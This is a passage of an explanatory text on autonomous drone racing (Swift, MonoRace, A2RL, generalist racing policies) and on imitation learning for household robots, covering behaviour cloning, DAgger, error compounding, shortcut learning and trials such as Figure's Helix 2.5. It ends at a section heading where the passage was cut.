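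Swift, built by a team led from the University of Zurich, was the first autonomous drone to beat human champions using only the sensors and computer it carried. Earlier programs had come close to expert speed, but cameras around the room had measured the drone's position for them. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe how the parts of Swift worked together:

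1. A tracking program estimated the drone's movement from camera images and from an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Small errors built up as the drone flew.
2. A neural network found the corners of the gates in the camera images.
3. Another program compared these corners with a map of the track and calculated where the drone had to be to see them at that angle.
4. A Kalman filter, a Bayes filter that represents the belief as a bell curve, combined the two position estimates.
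5. The policy, a small neural network, turned the result into commands for thrust and rotation, the same quantities that human pilots control.

The policy learned in a simulator through reinforcement learning. It received a reward for getting closer to the next gate and for keeping that gate in view, because seeing the gate made the position estimate more accurate.

In one dimension, the filter's correction is

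$$\hat x = x_{\text{track}} + K\,(x_{\text{gate}} - x_{\text{track}}), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_{\text{track}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{track}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{gate}}^2},$$

where $x_{\text{track}}$ is the position from the tracking program, $x_{\text{gate}}$ the position from the gates and the map, and each $\sigma$ the typical error. If the errors are 20 and 10 centimetres, $K$ is 0.8, and the filter mostly trusts the gates.

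Suppose somebody moves a gate 50 centimetres to the right without updating the map. The gate appears further right than expected, so the program calculates that the drone is 50 centimetres too far left, and the filter shifts the position estimate left by 40. The drone steers right to compensate and passes 10 centimetres from the centre of the moved gate. But its position estimate is now wrong, so it will start its turn towards the next gate 40 centimetres from where it should. The error lasts until the camera detects a gate that is in its mapped place.

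### Corrections from the race track itself

A policy trained only in simulation flew badly on the real drone, because the simulator got the aerodynamics slightly wrong and gave the policy perfect position estimates. The team had an early version of the policy fly the real track while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. They used data from these flights to learn a correction for each error.

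The errors in the physics were largely repeatable, so for each simulated situation the corrected simulator looked up the most similar recorded moments and added the error measured there. The errors in the position estimates varied from flight to flight, so the team fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that generated a different plausible error curve for each simulated race. The policy then trained further in the corrected simulator.

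Kaufmann and colleagues say that these errors depend on the environment, the drone, the track and the sensors. The corrections made the simulator accurate for one hall and one course, so a new course would have required new recordings. More traditional programs, which plan a path in advance and follow it, matched or beat Swift in an idealized simulation, but their performance collapsed when the physics and position estimates became realistic.

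### Fifteen wins and ten losses

The track had seven gates and a 75-metre lap, and each race was three laps long. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League champion; 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta, who had won two international titles; and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, the Swiss champion.

Swift won 15 of 25 races, but an evenly matched competitor would win at least that many about 21% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that Swift was better. Its speed is stronger evidence. Swift flew the fastest race, beating the best human time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent's drone, four from hitting a gate, and only two from being slower.

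Swift could not detect its opponent, so it flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. The human pilots slowed down when they had a clear lead, to reduce the risk of a crash. They could also carry on after hitting something at full speed if the drone still worked, whereas Swift was not trained to recover from a collision.

Swift and the human pilots each had some advantages. Swift measured its own acceleration with an inertial sensor and reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, but the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second. Both sides had specialised in the track, since each pilot had a week to practise on it and Swift's simulator had been corrected with data from it. The races did not show how either would have flown an unfamiliar course.

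Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that Swift's vision relied on the surroundings looking as they had in training, and that a change in lighting could make it fail. People cope with such changes easily. The team suggests training the gate detector and the model of position errors under more varied conditions.

### MonoRace and its faulty sensors

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) made specialisation harder at its April 2025 drone contest, where teams had no motion-capture system and could not measure the track precisely. Each drone carried one forward camera and an inertial sensor. The race was two laps through 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide.

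MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, won the time trial for autonomous drones and then a knockout tournament in which it met three human world champions. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while its opponents did not finish. The published results list no finishing time for either drone in the final, so MonoRace won the title without completing it. The fastest human time in any heat was 19.14 seconds.

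Like Swift, MonoRace used a map of the gates, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that MonoRace had no map. Its gate detector trained on seven artificial images for every real one, with random backgrounds, colours, brightness and blur. Its policy trained with wide domain randomization and sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second.

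The drones had hardware faults that no one had planned for. A long camera cable bent under acceleration and touched other electronics, which filled the images with coloured bars and displaced blocks. In ten recorded flights, between 8% and 75% of the images were corrupted. MonoRace completed the course with half of its images damaged because three parts of the software limited the harm. The gate detector found no gates in the damaged areas, a second program discarded corners that did not fit the expected shape, and the Kalman filter rejected positions too far from its prediction. When 75% of the images were corrupted, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed through one gate, then hit the next.

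Like the museum robot's entropy filter, the Kalman filter's rule could also discard the good images that would correct a badly wrong estimate.

The accelerometer had a different fault. It could measure up to 16 times gravity, but sharp turns and vibration together exceeded that, after which its readings were sometimes wildly wrong. The team added a check that compared each reading with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone. If they differed by more than 22 m/s², the software used the prediction. The team flew the policy that won the time trial seven times. Two of the four flights without the check ended in crashes, and all three with it succeeded. The sample is small, but replaying the logs of a crash showed that the filter with this check would have tracked the drone's path accurately. The check assumes that when the model and the sensor disagree, the model is right. If a propeller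 broke, the model could be wrong instead, and the software would then discard correct readings.

After a crash or repair, the flexible mount often left the camera pointing in a slightly different direction. The engineers flew a slow lap, then a program searched for the camera angles at which the mapped gates best matched the gates in the images. This calibration needed no outside measurements, but people still had to run it between flights.

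Bahnam and colleagues trained several policies and found that the faster ones were less reliable. The safest took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights, while the one that won the time trial took about 17 seconds and succeeded in five of seven flights. In simulation, each policy succeeded about 90% of the time. The simulator predicted lap times well, but it predicted crashes poorly because it did not include realistic vision errors.

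### Minchan Kim's win in January 2026

At the second A2RL championship, on 21 and 22 January 2026, TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds. The Delft team's best was 12.832 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026) reports that all the autonomous drones again had the same sensors, a single camera and an inertial sensor.

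TII Racing then met the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim in a best-of-nine final. Kim often let the machine take an early lead and flew clean, controlled laps behind it (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). The machine was fast but sometimes crashed, and the score was 4–4 after eight heats. In the ninth, the machine clipped a gate and could not recover.

Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said the difference was that Kim had fallen and carried on. Al Shehhi also said that lighting it had not trained for and disturbances from another drone nearby could disrupt the team's drone. Kim felt turbulence from the team's drone too, and kept some distance from it in the last heat.

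In a race between four autonomous drones earlier that day, two clipped gates almost immediately, one spiralled off course and one finished. MonoRace had crashed into another team's drone in a similar race in 2025 because it could not detect other aircraft. The Delft team won the main multi-drone race in 2026, so at least one team had improved within a year. Sharing a track with other drones was still much harder for these machines than flying on a clear one.

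### One extra gate

In all of these races, the drones flew courses their makers had prepared for. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), also in Zurich, trained policies on a single track, much as Swift had been trained. When they ran these policies in simulation on 40 unseen tracks, the success rate was 0.0%.

Two smaller experiments help to explain this. The policy receives the drone's velocity, orientation and rotation, its own previous command, and the positions of the next two gates. In the first experiment, the researchers added one gate to the figure-of-eight track a policy had trained on, exactly on the path it already flew. The drone passed through the new gate without having to change course, then became unstable and crashed. In the second, a policy trained on one track flew another and turned the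 wrong way at the first gate, because that was the direction of the first turn in training.

Green and colleagues conclude that such a policy memorises one sequence of situations and commands. The extra gate did not change the correct path, but it gave the network a combination of inputs it had never received. The researchers also examined the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training. The critic for a single-track policy assigned high values only to a narrow corridor through the gate, while the critic for a policy trained on many tracks assigned them to a broad region.

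Training a policy on one track after another doesn't produce a policy that can fly all of them. In one experiment with four tracks, the policy's success rate on each track fell to zero as soon as training moved to the next. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

An earlier method, Environment as Policy, reshaped the training tracks as the policy improved. It scored 2.4% on the 40 tracks, even though the researchers had limited the drone's thrust to help it.

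### Generating and replacing tracks

The new method trains on 96 tracks at once, so each update has to suit all of them. A program generates each track as follows:

1. It places random points in the flight space, at least a minimum distance apart.
2. It draws a smooth closed curve, called a spline, through or near the points.
3. It places gates at equal distances along the curve, each facing along it.
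4. It rejects the track and starts again if any gates are too close together or too near the edge.

The curve guarantees at least one smooth path through all the gates. Placing gates at random would produce many tracks that are impossible to fly or of little use for training the policy.

A track becomes less useful once the policy has stopped improving on it. For each track, the training program therefore looks at the last 600 rewards and calculates Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between reward and time. It is near 1 if the rewards rise steadily, near −1 if they fall and near 0 if they have levelled off. The program replaces the track with probability

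$$p_{\text{switch}} = \frac{1}{1 + 1000\rho^2}.$$

Replacement is certain when $\rho = 0$, and its probability falls to 9% when $\rho = 0.1$. A version that used a Kalman filter to estimate the trend in the rewards worked equally well. Each version switched tracks about 3,000 times during training.

The resulting policy completed 69.8% of runs on the unseen tracks. A version that used camera images completed 60.8%. The table gives lap times for the version without images on four tracks designed by people, none of which the generalist or the earlier method had trained on:

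| Track | Single-track specialist | Generalist | Earlier general method | Generalist on a real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.55 s | 2.94 s | 4.75 s | 3.27 s |
| BigS | 4.10 s | 4.51 s | 7.51 s | 4.63 s |
| Kidney | 2.34 s | 3.20 s | 4.94 s | 3.51 s |
| SplitS | 4.70 s | 5.14 s | crashed | 5.28 s |

The generalist flew 14.5% slower on average than specialists trained separately for each track. The difference was largest on the Kidney track, where its laps took 37% longer. On the real drone, it completed every test on all four tracks.

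### Which parts of the method mattered

To compare versions, Green and colleagues used a score that rewards both finishing and speed,

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{s_i}{T_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of tracks, $s_i$ is 1 if the policy completes track $i$ without crashing and 0 otherwise, and $T_i$ is its fastest lap time there. The full method scored 0.165, and the earlier general method 0.022.

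Replacing the track generator with uniformly random gate placement during training made the largest difference, lowering the score to 0.081. However, the generator had also produced 31 of the 40 test tracks, and people had designed the other nine. This put the policy trained on randomly placed gates at a disadvantage, so the comparison probably overstates how much the generator would help on other kinds of courses.

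Penalizing large network weights, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, also helped a great deal. Without the penalty, the best version scored about 0.111. The penalty had to be small, because one ten times larger than the best setting harmed training. Compared with never replacing tracks, replacing them at the right time raised the score by 10%, and replacing them at random lowered it by 3%.

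A policy with a recurrent network, which can use earlier observations, scored 13% lower than the simple policy without memory. Walking robots had used memory to infer hidden properties such as friction, but the racing policy received almost everything it needed at each moment, so earlier observations added little.

### Does generality cost speed?

These results are strong evidence that a drone does not have to fly slowly to cope with new tracks. The earlier general method was slow and still crashed on almost every track. On the three tracks in the table that the earlier method completed, the new policy's laps took 38% less time.

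The generalist receives the positions of the next two gates and can adjust to them, so it avoids much of the loss of a single fixed behaviour. But a specialist has in effect learned the whole track, and can set up its line for the third gate before the generalist receives that gate's position. Some of the 14.5% may be due to this shorter lookahead. Giving the generalist the position of a third gate would show how much.

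The generalist is also a good starting point for training a specialist. When the team trained it further on one track, it reached lower lap times than a specialist trained from scratch, with 23% as many training iterations on average. This further training would probably worsen its performance on other tracks, as happened with the policy trained on four tracks in turn.

Unreliability is a bigger problem than lost speed. Three runs in ten on unseen tracks still failed, and Green and colleagues note that a single crash often destroys a drone. They also say that human pilots, including non-experts, can usually finish an unfamiliar track on the first attempt, though they did not test this, and a beginner may finish slowly. The camera version scored only 0.052 with nearly the same success rate, so its laps must have been much slower.

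### Lighting, opponents and rules

The new policy's success on unseen layouts is little evidence that it could handle changes in appearance. In the real flights, a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, and a computer on the ground ran the policy. The camera version flew only in simulation, where it received the drone's exact speed and orientation, along with small, simplified images that showed the next gate brightest and later gates darker. It did not have to find a gate in glare, recognise a round one or work out which gate came next. MonoRace found real gates by camera, but its software relied on the gates being rectangular. Green and colleagues say they have yet to examine conditions including moving gates, new obstacles and other families of tracks, and their drone always flew alone.

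The AI Grand Prix, a contest founded by the defence company Anduril, tests controllers against some of these changes in one event. All teams fly identical drones, and the contest website warned that they might get only rough gate positions. *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition* (Troha, 2026) reports that a Georgia Tech team, one of the leaders in the virtual rounds, avoided reinforcement learning because it expected classical methods to transfer more safely to real drones.

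Fifteen teams reached the semifinal in California in September 2026. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that one drone flew into the frame of the first gate at full speed. A Czech team's drone flew carefully through each gate before looking for the next, which its makers compared to a robot vacuum cleaner crossing a flat. The team came ninth and qualified for the final. The organisers promised consistent indoor lighting for fairness, so the contest was not designed to test large changes of light, but they warned that spectators' camera flashes might disturb the drones in the final.

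If the organisers changed the race rules by reversing the order of the gates, Green and colleagues' policy would receive the new order through its normal inputs. But it would have no input for a five-second penalty for touching a gate, or for a rule that a slower drone must give way. Its developers would have to change the reward and retrain it. The original training took about two hours for the version without images. A human pilot could start flying more carefully as soon as the referee announced the penalty.

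## Learning from demonstrations, from single tasks to unfamiliar homes, 2010 to 2026

A reward for a well-made bed is harder to write down than a reward for flying through a gate, and simulators handle cloth badly, so many builders of household robots use imitation learning. In its simplest form, called behaviour cloning, a person steers the robot through the task and a network learns to match the recorded actions.

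Behaviour cloning treats the recordings like a set of labelled photographs. Labelling one photograph doesn't affect which comes next, but a robot's action changes what its cameras see a moment later, so small mistakes grow. The recordings also often contain shortcuts.

### How one mistake leads to the next

Suppose people have recorded a robot arm carrying a full cup to a tray, always along the middle of the table. A policy trained on the recordings copies them well but drifts a centimetre to the left. None of the recordings shows the cup there, so the next action is a little more likely to be wrong and may take the cup further left. The policy's own error has caused a distribution shift, even though the lamp, the table and the task are unchanged.

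In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University proved a limit on the damage. Let $T$ be the number of steps in the task and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations in which the demonstrator gets. Each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad), and $C$ is the expected total cost of a run. Then

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

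where $\hat\pi$ is the copy and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator. The square has a simple origin. There are $T$ steps at which the first mistake can happen, each with a probability of about $\varepsilon$, and a mistake can spoil at most the $T$ steps of the run.

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100. A run of 100 steps can't have more than 100 bad steps, so the bound is uninformative at this length. A simple model gives a more useful estimate. If the policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and never recovers from one, it completes 37% of runs without a mistake ($0.99^{100}$), and on average 37 of the 100 steps are bad.

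| Steps in the task | Average bad steps, no recovery | Ross and Bagnell's limit | Limit if each mistake costs 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 10.9 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 100 | 5 |

A policy that looks almost perfect on a short task can be useless on a long one, even if its error rate on the recorded demonstrations is the same for both.

### Labelling the robot's own mistakes

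The last column of the table needs a policy that can get back on course. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a way to train one, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation):

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of these situations with the action the expert would have taken.
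4. Add the labelled situations to the data, retrain, and repeat.

In the cup example, the data would now include images of the cup a centimetre too far left, labelled with a movement to the right. Apart from a small remainder, the limit becomes

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If $u$ is 5 steps, an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps adds at most 5 steps to the cost, and doubling the length of the task only doubles that limit.

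The 0.01 is now harder to achieve, however, because it applies to the situations the robot itself gets into, many of which are messier than anything in a clean demonstration. Labelling is also awkward, because an expert has to judge the right action from a recording, without feeling how the robot responds, and somebody has to let a half-trained policy control a real machine.

Linear growth depends on $u$ being small, a condition called recoverability. An arm that drifts a centimetre can move back, but if it drops a glass it can't undo the mistake, and $u$ may be as large as the number of steps left in the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid loss that grows with the square of the task's length in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert for more labels during training. If the expert always does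 the same thing in the same situation, behaviour cloning from $N$ demonstrations already achieves an expected loss of about $|S|T^2/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of possible states and $T$ is the task's length. A task twice as long would then need four times as many demonstrations for the same loss.

### Why a steering angle is harder to copy than a chess move

These results count an action as either right or wrong. That suits a chess program, which can choose exactly the move the expert chose. A robot's joint angles and speeds are continuous, so its actions nearly always differ slightly from the expert's, and its performance depends on how those small differences add up.

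Suppose a policy makes a new error of 1 millimetre at every step and the deviation left over from earlier steps is multiplied by $\lambda$:

$$e_{t+1} = \lambda e_t + 1 \text{ mm}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.95, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 2 centimetres. After 100 steps, the total reaches 10 centimetres if $\lambda$ is 1, and 2.6 metres if $\lambda$ is 1.05. $\lambda$ depends on both the robot and the policy, so a robot that would settle if left alone can drift further and further off course because the policy's corrections are wrong.

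Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitating policy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when disturbances die out by themselves and the expert behaves smoothly and always acts the same way in the same state. In some tasks that meet these conditions, this happens to every smooth policy that chooses one action at a time from the current state alone. Adding the same amount of randomness to the policy's actions in every state doesn't help.

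The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations aren't enough to tell which world is real. Doing nothing would keep both worlds stable but would not match the demonstrations. Any policy of this simple kind that copies the demonstrations well therefore makes small errors grow in at least one world.

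In a simulation of such a task, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly. Doing nothing and taking random actions both produced larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up, and in the end both did better than every learned policy. The researchers constructed this task as a worst case. It shows that a low error on the recordings can't rule out exponential error growth, but it doesn't show that errors grow exponentially in a typical household task.

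### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Robot builders had already found that action chunking and exploratory data collection help, and Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

With action chunking, the policy outputs a short sequence of actions, and the robot carries them all out before the policy processes the next image. This gives the policy fewer chances to react wrongly to its own small errors. During a chunk, those errors fade if the robot is stable without the policy's help. Many robot arms are stable in this way because the policy only specifies positions, and a fast, conventional controller in the arm moves the joints there.

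Chunking slows a robot's reactions to changes in its environment. If a robot carries out 50 actions a second in chunks of 25, the policy can go half a second without using a new image. A cup that slips out of the gripper falls 1.2 metres in that time.

If the robot is unstable on its own, like a humanoid that has to keep its balance, chunking isn't enough. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no algorithm that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can then rule out exponential growth in error. Zhang and colleagues therefore change the demonstrations by adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording. The noise repeatedly pushes the robot slightly off course, so the data include the expert's corrections. This works as long as the expert can recover from such pushes. In tests with a simulated running robot, sufficiently large noise helped about as much as methods that consult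 the expert over many rounds.

Noise exposes the policy to situations close to a demonstration, such as the cup being a centimetre to the left, but never to the same cup on a different table.

### Tables that predict the task

Controllers easily learn shortcuts like the red mat in the first section's mug example when the recordings come from a few separate places, each with its own tasks.

Suppose a company collects demonstrations in two laboratories. In the first, which has a white table, operators record 1,000 demonstrations of putting a cup in a sink. In the second, which has a wooden table, they record 1,000 of putting a cup on a shelf. Every recording comes with a written instruction, but the colour of the table predicts the action just as well, so a policy can fit the training data equally well while ignoring the instruction. In a kitchen with a wooden table, that policy may put the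 cup on the shelf when asked to put it in the sink.

Another 10,000 recordings made in the same way would not reduce the problem. Recording 50 demonstrations of each task in the other laboratory would help far more. A policy that uses the table to decide which task to do would then be wrong in 100 of the 2,100 recordings, so training would favour policies that follow the instruction, though only by about 5%.

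A policy can also come to depend on the camera's position. If the camera never moved during recording, each spot in the image always corresponded to the same spot on the table, so the policy can learn to reach 20 centimetres forward whenever the cup is in the lower left. If somebody later bumps the camera, the cup appears elsewhere in the image and the arm reaches for the wrong place.

Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, tried to remove such shortcuts by changing the training procedure and leaving the data alone. Their method has two stages:

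1. The part of the network that produces motions trains without any images. It receives the instruction, the robot's joint positions and the position and angle that the hand should have at the end of the current chunk. It can't connect motions with the background, because it never receives the background.
2. The images then come in through a narrow channel of 100 learned vectors. Training requires these vectors to predict where the hand should end up, which encourages them to carry spatial information that the task needs.

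The researchers applied this to four existing models and trained them only on the original demonstrations. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test with changes to camera, lighting, layout and other conditions, success rose by 3.87 to 10.70 percentage points. On real robots, it rose by 13.3 to 16.7 points over three tasks with new camera positions, new lighting and distracting objects. Success under the original conditions stayed the same or improved.

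Part of the gain may have come from better information about where the hand should go, so the higher scores alone don't show how much the models had relied on shortcuts. Lin and colleagues therefore also changed the images and the goals separately, to check that the policy responded to changes that should affect its actions. The method can't remove every shortcut. In the example with the two tables, the colour of the table also predicts the final position of the hand, so information about the colour could still pass through the narrow channel.

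### Vision-language-action models

A more ambitious remedy is to learn from far more varied data. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Builders usually start with a network already trained on internet images and text, then train it further on robot recordings. Mehta and colleagues write such a policy as $\pi(a_{t:t+H} \mid h_t, c)$. The only difference from the policy in the first section is that this one outputs a chunk of $H$ future actions.

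The models differ in how they produce the motion. RT-2 and OpenVLA divide the range of each movement into intervals and predict an interval for each movement in turn, much as a language model predicts words. Others start from random numbers and refine them into a smooth motion. Simchowitz and colleagues proved exponential error growth for simple policies, which don't include this second type. In their simulation, one policy of the second type drifted less than ordinary behaviour cloning.

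Researchers hoped that broad data would fix both faults. A network that has learned from millions of pictures of cups should recognise a cup on any table. Across recordings from hundreds of rooms, the colour of the table should no longer predict the action. Recordings by many operators should also include plenty of slips and corrections, which DAgger is designed to collect. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that models with large-scale pretraining have become the default for robots that handle objects.

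Pictures and text from the internet don't contain robot motions, however. A network can learn from them what a towel looks like but not how hard to pull on it. It still has to learn from the robot recordings how images relate to motions, and it can learn a shortcut there even if it recognises every object in the room. The four models that Lin and colleagues improved had all started from broadly pretrained networks.

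### How many homes does a robot need?

If robots learn shortcuts because their training data covers too few settings, they should succeed more often in new places when the data covers more settings. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, tested this in 2025 with π0.5, a model that controls wheeled robots with two arms. The company trained the model on about 400 hours of recordings of such robots in various real homes, recordings from other kinds of robots, and images and text from the web. It then had the wheeled robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the data.

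The company trained several versions of the model, each on data from between 3 and 104 locations. Average performance in new homes generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 performed about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes. The performance gap $G$ from the first section, measured here between familiar and unfamiliar homes, had almost disappeared.

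A gap of zero means only that the robot did no worse in a new home than in a familiar one. It could still have done its chores unreliably in both, since the score gave credit for completing part of a task. Performance also depended on recordings from other robots, not just on the number of homes. It fell considerably when the company left those recordings out, although the other robots had never done the test tasks in those homes.

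### Three chores in thirty rented homes

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reported a larger trial on 17 September 2026. It rented 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data, and had its humanoid, running a new model called Helix 2.5, tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds.

The model first learned from Index, a collection of videos of people doing everyday things. Figure's *Introducing Index* reported that contributors in more than 100 countries had uploaded over 16 million videos through the company's app. By the time of the trial, the collection was growing by about 35 minutes every second, according to Леви in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. That is about 50,000 hours a day, compared with the 400 hours that Physical Intelligence had recorded with its mobile robots. But the videos show human hands and bodies, so Figure then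 trained the model separately for each chore on task data from other places.

The trial was therefore zero-shot for the homes and objects, but not for the chores. Figure set the test toys, towels and bedding aside in advance, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that none appeared in the task data. The robot worked with the beds and sofas already in the homes. It used one fixed policy per chore in all 30 homes.

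A run counted as a success only if the robot put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, folded four towels and put them in a basket, or got two pillows and both upper corners of a duvet to the head of the bed and spread the duvet flat. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) lists the time limits as one minute per toy, three per towel, and one for each pillow and each side of the duvet. A partly finished chore counted as a failure, and so did any run in which a person had to step in for safety.

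To find out what the videos contributed, Figure trained a second set of policies without them. It kept the network design, the training settings, the task data and the test conditions the same. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) reproduces the company's counts:

| Chore | Without the human videos | With the human videos |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
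| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure reports the overall result without the videos as 9% in its text and 8% in its chart, and the counts come to 8.3%. Figure measured the results itself, and says that it fixed the grading rules beforehand and that the evaluations were blind.

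### What the 56% does and doesn't measure

A difference of 48 percentage points over 420 trials per version is too large to be due to chance, even allowing for repeated trials in the same home. Only the pretraining differed, so the comparison is also good evidence that the human videos caused the improvement.

However, the baseline was a network that began with random weights. Most vision-language-action models begin with a network trained on internet data, as did Figure's previous model, Helix 02. The experiment shows that learning from human videos is much better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than the usual pretraining on internet data. Index may also contain towels and beds very similar to those in the test, since the reported check for overlap covered only the task data.

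Scores for whole chores understate how well both versions perform single movements. If each of the four towels had the same independent chance of success, a 62% success rate for all four would mean about 89% per towel with the videos, compared with 54% without them. For each of 14 toys, the rates would be 94% with the videos and 81% without. These are rough upper estimates, because failures probably cluster in difficult homes. They again show the effect of task length, since a robot that puts away 94% of toys still leaves something on the floor in most rooms.

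Two competitors saw the 56% as a bad result. In 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), Tony Zhao, who runs the household robot company Sunday Robotics, says that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and notes that the robot failed in nearly half of its trials. Sunday's own system folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%, but each attempt involved a single garment. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion control company Synapticon, takes the numbers as proof that imitation learning doesn't generalise, because he argues that a system that generalises would work in a new place every time.

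Zhao's point is sound, but Ensslen's argument doesn't separate brittleness from difficulty. A robot that fails at 44% of chores in new homes might fail at 44% in familiar ones too, in which case unfamiliarity would not explain the failures. Testing Helix 2.5 in homes where Figure had collected task data would be the best way to find out. Infobae reports the closest comparison, which covers one of the chores. Helix 2.5, tested in the 30 new homes, matched the success rate of a Helix 02 policy that Figure had trained and tested in the same place, and it used half as much task data. This suggests that many of the failures happened because the chores are hard for the robot anywhere, but the evidence is weak because the two models also differ in other ways.

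The homes may also have been easier than ordinary ones. The 极客公园 reporter thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. Figure's staff scattered the toys and crumpled the bedding, but no families were living in the rented homes, so there was no dog on the bed or child taking toys back out of the basket.

### Will more data be enough?

Figure bases its optimism on another experiment, in which it trained four models, each on twice as much of Index as the one before. With more data, the models got better at predicting actions in recordings they had not trained on. Figure used the results of the first three models to forecast the fourth's before training it, and the error was 0.54% of the total improvement from the first model to the fourth. If success in homes improves as steadily, collecting more video would fix most of the remaining failures.

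But the forecast was about prediction error on recordings, and the arithmetic of compounding mistakes shows how loosely that error is connected with finished chores. Nobody has published a curve of whole-chore success in new homes against the amount of human video. The shape of that curve matters a great deal. Suppose the failure rate falls with the amount of data $n$ as

$$F(n) \propto n^{-\alpha}.$$

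Cutting the failure rate from 44% to 1% would take 44 times as much data if $\alpha$ is 1, but about 1,900 times as much if $\alpha$ is 0.5. Even at 1%, a household robot doing ten chores a day would fail about once every ten days.

Sceptics doubt that failures would keep falling at a steady rate, because the remaining ones come from situations that are each very rare. Suppose one chore in 100 involves something odd. If there are 1,000 kinds of oddity, each turning up once in 100,000 chores, recordings of 100,000 chores would miss about 37% of the kinds. If there are 100,000 kinds, each turning up once in 10 million chores, the same recordings would miss 99% of them. The robot would meet something odd equally often in both cases, but it would need 100 times as much data in the second to be equally well prepared.

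The calculation treats every kind of oddity as a separate lesson, which is too pessimistic if one response works for many of them. Some of Helix 2.5's behaviour suggests that one can. After a bad fold, the robot backed away, changed its stance or walked around the bed to fix it, and these corrections are useful whatever caused the bad fold. A policy that recovers in this way keeps $u$ small, so a mistake sets it back a few steps instead of ruining the whole chore. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how many odd situations need a response that the data don't contain. A misplaced pillow needs only the usual correction, but a cat asleep under the duvet needs a different response, because pulling harder could hurt it.

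The results so far support the optimists on ordinary variation between homes, such as a higher bed, a thicker towel or a different lamp. Physical Intelligence's robots did better as the number of training homes grew, and human videos made Figure's robot nearly seven times as successful. The trials are too small to settle the question for rare situations. Even if Helix 2.5 had completed all 420 chores, its true failure rate could have been as high as about 0.7%, and most of the cases that worry the sceptics would be rarer than that.

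Companies that sell household robots don't seem to expect data alone to prepare their robots for every situation soon. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved. 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise it in unfamiliar or complicated tasks. If 1X recorded those sessions and retrained the robot on them, the data would be much like the data used in DAgger, where an expert shows the right action in situations the robot's own actions led to. Because the recordings would come from inside people's homes, owners would have to agree to their use as training data.

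## Testing general-purpose policies with controlled changes, 2023 to 2026

The rented homes in Figure's trial may have differed from the training data in light, furniture and bedding at once, so it is unclear which differences caused the failures. Since 2025 several groups have tested vision-language-action models by changing one condition at a time, mostly with the same set of simulated tasks. Models with nearly perfect scores performed much worse when conditions changed.

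### Why LIBERO scores are so high

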